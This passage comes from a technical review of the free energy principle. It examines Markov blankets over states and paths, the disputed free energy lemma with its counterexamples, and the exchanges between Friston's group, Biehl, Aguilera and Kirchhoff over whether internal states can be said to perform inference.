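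Growth and ageing are harder, because the relations between variables may change over a lifetime. In Pearson's simulation, the correlation between interior and exterior, given the flux, was −0.097 in the youngest third of spots and about four times as strong in the older ones. The field as a whole stayed in a statistically stable regime, but no individual spot did. A density estimated from all the spots describes a population of mixed ages, and a blanket in that density would not necessarily be a blanket for any one spot at any one time.

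Constant noise is a further idealisation. In the 2022 paper, Friston and his co-authors let Q vary and include the correction term Λ, but keep Γ constant. In a cell, the randomness of a reaction depends on how many molecules are present, so Γ also varies, and its derivatives enter Λ alongside those of Q.

### From states to paths

The same paper contains an alternative that avoids the steady state. In place of the probability of finding the system in a state, it uses the probability of a whole trajectory, given where it starts. The negative logarithm of this probability is the action:

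A = ∫ [¼(dx/dt − f)ᵀΓ⁻¹(dx/dt − f) + ½∇·f] dt + constant

The first term measures how far the path's velocity departs from the flow, relative to the strength of the noise. A path that requires a long run of unlikely random fluctuations has a high action. Friston and colleagues justify neglecting the second term for short times or very weak noise, and the most likely path then follows the flow. The formula does not contain a steady-state density.

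If the noise in the four groups is independent, the action is a sum of four parts, one for the motion of each group. Under sparse coupling, the parts for η and s contain no internal states, and the parts for a and μ contain no external states. No part contains both η and μ, so the internal and external paths are independent given the entire path of the blanket, provided the internal and external states were independent at the start, given the blanket.

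So sparse coupling creates a blanket between paths, without any condition on Q or H. Sakthivadivel had conjectured something similar in a comment on the linear results, expecting worries about solenoidal flow to "go away when states go away". In the three-variable example, the leftover correlation came from the blanket variable's past, so fixing the variable's whole path removes the correlation.

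The path-based version drops the steady-state density, the decomposition of the flow and the restrictions on solenoidal coupling. It keeps the noisy equation of motion, a time-independent flow, constant Γ, and the division into four groups with sparse coupling. Friston and his co-authors still introduce the theory with systems that return to characteristic states, although the calculation above does not use this property.

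In the older derivation, the steady state stood in for persistence, and persistence was supposed to explain why a thing has a blanket. Now the blanket follows solely from which variables influence which, so a thing can have one without persisting. For example, the water levels of two ponds fed by the same stream are independent given the stream's complete history, whether the ponds last for centuries or dry up in a week. The blanket is also much larger than before, because it consists of a complete history rather than a present state. Given only the blanket's present state, inside and outside can be as dependent as they were in the critics' examples, which matters for whether the inside can be said to infer anything.

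As Sakthivadivel notes, Friston's 2019 monograph presents generalised coordinates (position, velocity, acceleration and so on) as the proper setting for the principle's dynamics. A path driven by noise without memory is too jagged to have a velocity, so the theory needs smoother noise in these coordinates than the derivation's starting equation has.

Defining a blanket over states or over paths does not determine which variables belong to it when a thing moves. One of Pearson's spots drifts across the grid, so a grid point outside it at one time can be inside it later. The derivations above, however, assign each variable permanently to one group. Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents a method for detecting blankets that move. But finding a moving boundary does not by itself show that it screens the inside from the outside,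 since Pearson's spots had clear boundaries that did not screen them in this way.

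## Do internal states infer external states?

Suppose a system has a steady state, an exact Markov blanket, and no solenoidal links that would disrupt its descent on surprisal. That descent counts as inference only if there is also a variational density q that depends on the internal states and stays close to p(η | b).

### The free energy lemma of 2013

Friston's original lemma asserts that a suitable q exists. The current internal state sets the belief, written q(η | μ), and the autonomous states follow

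f_a = (Q_aa − Γ_aa)∇_aF and f_μ = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ)∇_μF

The lemma starts from the same two equations with the surprisal ℑ(π) in place of F. Since F is ℑ(π) plus the divergence D[q ‖ p], both pairs of equations can hold only if the divergence adds nothing to the flow. When noise acts on every variable, the gradients of D with respect to a and μ must then be zero at every state.

Biehl and colleagues point out that the 2013 proof never constructs such a q and only discusses what would follow from having one. Their Observation 4 is that such a q need not exist, and they give counterexamples for the 2013 equations and for the versions that keep more solenoidal terms.

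Gaussians with unit variance show why. Let p(η | b) have mean m(s, a) and let q(η | μ) have mean ν(μ). The divergence is half the squared gap between the means:

D = ½(ν(μ) − m(s, a))²

If m changes with a, then D does too, because ν depends only on μ and cannot change with a to match m, so no suitable q exists. If m depends on s alone, the gradient in a is zero, but the gradient in μ is zero for every s only if ν is constant. The lemma then holds only for a belief that ignores the internal state. This case includes the linear systems treated as the proper ones in the 2021 reply, because sparse coupling and its solenoidal condition make η and a independent given the other variables.

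The 2013 proof also argued that zero gradients mean that the divergence is at its minimum, and that q therefore equals the true conditional distribution. This does not follow, because a function whose gradient is zero everywhere is constant and can have any value. Suppose ν is 10 for every internal state, and m is 0 for some sensory state. The gradients in a and μ are then zero, as the lemma requires, but ν and m differ by 10 and the divergence is 50. With ν = 100, the divergence is 5,000. In Observation 5, Biehl and colleagues point out that the existence of a suitable q places no upper limit on its distance from p(η | b).

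If q can also depend on s and a, the lemma is trivially true, since one can set q equal to p(η | b), but the belief no longer has to involve the internal states. Using generalised coordinates does not avoid the counterexamples either. By Observation 6, any ordinary system can be turned into one in generalised coordinates that behaves like infinitely many independent copies of it, so the counterexamples also apply to the 2014 version.

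### Beliefs encoded by an average

In their 2021 reply, Friston and colleagues say that these arguments concern the wrong variable. The belief belongs to the expected internal state given the blanket, μ(b), and they acknowledge that the 2013 paper did not specify this. Under "Observation Two", they accept that the divergence can be arbitrarily large and call this unremarkable. A constant divergence leaves the motion unchanged, whether it is 0 or 50.

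They keep the monograph's exact and approximate versions. Only the approximate version specifies how internal states parameterise the belief, by choosing a form for q, but they admit that nothing then guarantees a constant divergence. Their "Observation Three" adds that any remaining gradient of the divergence is the difference between the actual flow and a descent on free energy. They therefore claim only that a system can be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

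The thermometer example shows what this allows. The scale beside the mercury column converts its height into a belief about the air temperature. If the scale were printed ten degrees too high, the mercury would move exactly as before. The error would be the same at every temperature, so the reply's test could not detect it. The height would still carry the information, and a defender can argue that this makes a constant error harmless, but whoever prints the scale would then decide what the column's belief is.

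*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) gives the condition under which, in systems with a Gaussian steady state, a map σ turns the expected internal state into the expected external state for every blanket state b, so that σ(μ(b)) = η(b). Friston had described this relation in the monograph as generalised synchrony, in which the state of one coupled system becomes a function of the state of the other. The paper's lemma shows that σ exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. Otherwise, a single expected internal state would correspond to different expected external states. If the couplings are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, the condition holds with probability one.

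Each internal state μ then encodes a Gaussian centred on σ(μ), with the same spread as p(η | b). When μ equals μ(b), this Gaussian is exactly p(η | b) and free energy is minimal for that blanket state. In this rigorous sense, expected internal states encode the right belief. Da Costa and colleagues extend the result to action: given the sensory states, the expected active and internal states together minimise free energy. They relate this to the feedback controllers that engineers use.

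However, the result requires few assumptions. It uses the steady-state density and does not restrict which variables influence which. Da Costa and colleagues give an example in which internal and external states influence each other directly. Aguilera and colleagues, who list the map as their Assumption 2, note that it can exist without a Markov blanket. The construction also treats internal and external states alike, so where σ can be inverted, the external states encode beliefs about the internal ones, and the air would count as inferring the height of the mercury.

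Da Costa and colleagues also simulated the return from a surprising blanket state. Free energy fell almost steadily on average, though they note that strong solenoidal flow can make it rise for a while. They attribute the fall to probable states having low free energy. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) likewise traces the appearance of inference to the recovery of the steady state, and holds that expected internal states only "appear to engage in variational inference".

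### The actual internal state

Biehl and colleagues exempt this newer version from their proofs, but they question why one should say that the internal states encode the belief when the blanket states already do. The expected internal state μ(b) is a function of the blanket alone, so anyone who knows b can compute it without observing the internal states. The actual internal state may also spend little time near μ(b), and if there is a Markov blanket, the internal state can never predict the outside better than the blanket does.

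The first example density in Da Costa and colleagues shows how much this can matter. It has one external variable η, one blanket variable b and one internal variable μ. The Hessian has 2 in each diagonal entry, 1 in the entries linking b to η and μ, and 0 in those linking η and μ. Given b, the expected external and internal states both equal −b/2, so σ leaves μ unchanged, and an internal state of 0.8 encodes a belief centred on 0.8. The table compares three ways of guessing the external state.

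| Guess for η | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Expected internal state, μ(b) | 0.50 |
| Zero, on every occasion | 0.75 |
| Actual internal state, μ | 1.00 |

The actual internal state encodes a belief whose centre is a worse guess at the external state than zero every time. The internal state does carry some information, since guessing μ/3 would reduce the error to 0.67. But q has the wrong centre and spread for an observer who sees only μ, because it uses μ in place of μ(b), and here two thirds of the variance of μ is unrelated to the blanket.

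This difficulty is easy to miss in the thermometer example because the column hardly fluctuates once the volume of mercury is fixed. Brains might avoid it by averaging. If many neurons respond to the same blanket state with independent noise, their mean response will be close to its expected value. This is a reasonable hypothesis about brains, but it does not follow from having a Markov blanket and a steady state.

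### The average flow and the moving average

The second objection of Aguilera and colleagues concerns motion. The derivation gives the average flow of a variable, its mean rate of change over all occasions on which the blanket has a given value. The claim about inference concerns how the expected states η(b) and μ(b) change as the blanket changes. Aguilera and his co-authors found that the 2019 papers used one symbol for both, and they call the implicit identification Assumption 3\*:

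dη(b)/dt ≈ average of f_η given b

A two-variable system shows the difference exactly:

dη/dt = −η + b/2 + ω_η

db/dt = −b + η/2 + ω_b

The noise is equally strong in η and b, and the couplings are symmetric, so there is no solenoidal flow. The expected external state is η(b) = b/2. At b = 2 it is 1, and the average flow of η is −1 + 1 = 0. But b drifts at −2 + ½ = −1.5 on average, and η(b) changes half as fast as b, so the expected external state is changing at −0.75.

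Both numbers are correct. Across all occasions when b is 2, the mean of η is initially stationary, but b is falling, and the best guess based on b falls with it. A system that infers its surroundings from its blanket would have to follow that guess.

If Q acts only within groups, the average flow of η given b is proportional to the average slope of −ln p(η | b), weighted by p(η | b). That average is zero for any smooth density that vanishes at infinity. The same holds for the internal states. So in systems that meet the strict solenoidal condition, the average flow does match the free energy gradient at the expected state, because both are zero.

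For weak coupling, where C holds the couplings between variables, Aguilera and colleagues derive

dη(b)/dt ≈ −½(C_ηb + C_bηᵀ)(b − ω_b)

average flow ≈ ½(C_ηb − C_bηᵀ)b

At this order, the two agree only if there is no noise and the blanket does not affect the surroundings, so that the agent merely observes.

They also simulated the discrepancy in a chain-like system with random couplings of ±0.1, adding up the average flow over time and comparing the total with the true η(b). The total drifted like a random walk, while the true value kept returning to its mean. The same happened in a one-way loop with a hundredth of the noise and no action on the environment. This is strong evidence against Assumption 3\*, which treats the average flow as an equation of motion, but weaker evidence against a theory that never proposed adding up the average flow.

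Their Appendix C has a more extreme case, with dη/dt = −η + 1.2b and db/dt = −η − b plus noise. At b = 1 the expected external state is about 0.05. The average flow is about +1.15, which points away from zero, yet η(b) is moving back towards zero at about −0.05. However, this system spirals, so it has the kind of solenoidal link between η and b that the theory excludes. Without that link, the average flow is zero, as in the symmetric example, so under the theory's conditions it is uninformative rather than misleading.

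Friston and colleagues had already retreated from the strict reading in their 2021 reply, writing that the inferential interpretation holds "only in expectation — or on average". They compared this to the way neuroscientists average a brain's responses to a repeated stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues call this Assumption 3\*\*: if the average flow points down the free energy gradient, the system behaves on average as if it were minimising free energy. They object that σ connects expected states, not average flows, so the argument needs a new map, which they derive for some linear systems. More fundamentally, they object that the average flow leaves out the system's history. In their analogy, even if a population maximises fitness on average, we can infer little from that about what one organism will do next.

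The comparison with brain responses is also inexact. An averaged brain response is measured over a period after the stimulus, during which the brain's sensory and active states keep changing. The average flow gives only the rate of change at one instant, for one value of the blanket.

### Three responses from 2022

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) address the two readings most directly, in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. They agree that the average of a flow is not the flow of an average. They trace the confusion to an equation in the 2019 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston that should have had averaging brackets around its left-hand side, and they deny that the principle ever needed Assumption 3\*. But the omission affected the 2019 argument, which used the chain rule to pass from the motion of η(b) to that of μ(b). Aguilera and colleagues had noted that this step is valid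 only for rates of change of the expected states. With the brackets restored, the equation is correct, but for a Gaussian density and a Q that acts only within groups, it reduces to 0 = 0.

Their other correction is that the gradient of surprisal in η and the gradient of free energy in μ belong to different spaces, and a linear map between them guarantees only that they vanish together. They illustrate this with two flows in a plane. One runs straight to the origin, and rotating it by 90 degrees gives the other, which circles the origin forever. The point is sound, but it also weakens the inferential reading, because internal and external states related in this way would share little beyond a resting point.

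In *Particular flows and attracting sets*, Heins agrees that the average internal flow does not generally follow free energy gradients, and observes that the gradient at μ(b) is zero. He therefore looks at actual internal states away from μ(b). In the example density above, without solenoidal flow, the slope of free energy in μ is twice the slope of surprisal, so the actual internal state drifts down the free energy gradient, towards the point where its belief would be correct.

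Heins adds solenoidal links and examines where the internal and blanket states come to rest when the external state is held fixed. A link between η and b rotates the line of resting points away from the line μ = μ(b), but a link between b and μ does not, however strong it is. In this three-variable system, though, the link between b and μ also lets external states act directly on internal ones. Heins suspects that the resting points also satisfy μ = μ(b) with four groups of variables if no solenoidal link joins the autonomous states to the rest. This is correct because Q_αα − Γ_αα is invertible, so the autonomous states stop drifting only where the slope of ℑ(π) in α is zero, which in a Gaussian system puts μ at μ(b).

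This restores part of the inferential reading for actual internal states. They are always pulled towards the value that encodes the right belief, although circulation can make their route indirect. The pull does not ensure that they get close. In the example density, it acts at every moment, but the actual internal state is still a worse guess than zero.

Sakthivadivel, writing alone, concedes more. He accepts that free energy gradients are uninformative about linear systems and says this is by design. A linear system settles at a fixed point when averaged over the noise, so it matches a most likely state but has no moving one to track. (*On Bayesian Mechanics* draws the same distinction between mode-matching and mode-tracking.) He regards a few simulated trajectories as unrepresentative of the average, and conjectures that a path-based formulation would recover genuine tracking. But η(b)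 does move in a linear system whenever the blanket moves, as the symmetric example shows. Giving up linear systems is also a loss, because they are the simplest systems to which the exact results of Da Costa and colleagues apply.

Aguilera and his co-authors answered the commentaries in *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023). They describe their target, the "approximate Bayesian inference lemma" of the 2019 papers, as one theory among several, and they consider testing such claims on specific models the main value of their work.

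### What "as if" means

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also write that the principle leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. Friston has since discussed the phrase "as if" in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a comment on Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025). He argues that the phrase signals a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations, and need not signal an approximation. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and velocity and describe its orbit exactly at that scale, although someone planning a landing needs to know about the craters. In the same way, he argues, the dynamics of large populations of neurons can be described exactly as inference.

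The appeal to populations fits the mathematics, since averaging over many neurons could bring the actual internal state close to μ(b). But while the moon's position and velocity predict where it will be tomorrow, redescribing μ(b) as a belief adds no predictions to those of the equations of motion. Friston and colleagues instead see the practical value in design, where an engineer can start from a model of how causes produce sensations and build a system that descends the corresponding free energy.

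In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff accepts that the description can be exact, but only within an idealised model. He compares it to Galileo's claim that a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped cavity will climb to the same height on the other, which holds only without friction or air resistance. Just as a smoother track brings a real ball closer to that height, a smaller spread of μ around μ(b) brings the actual internal state closer to encoding p(η | b). Researchers could therefore test how well the idealisation fits a simulated system by measuring that spread directly.
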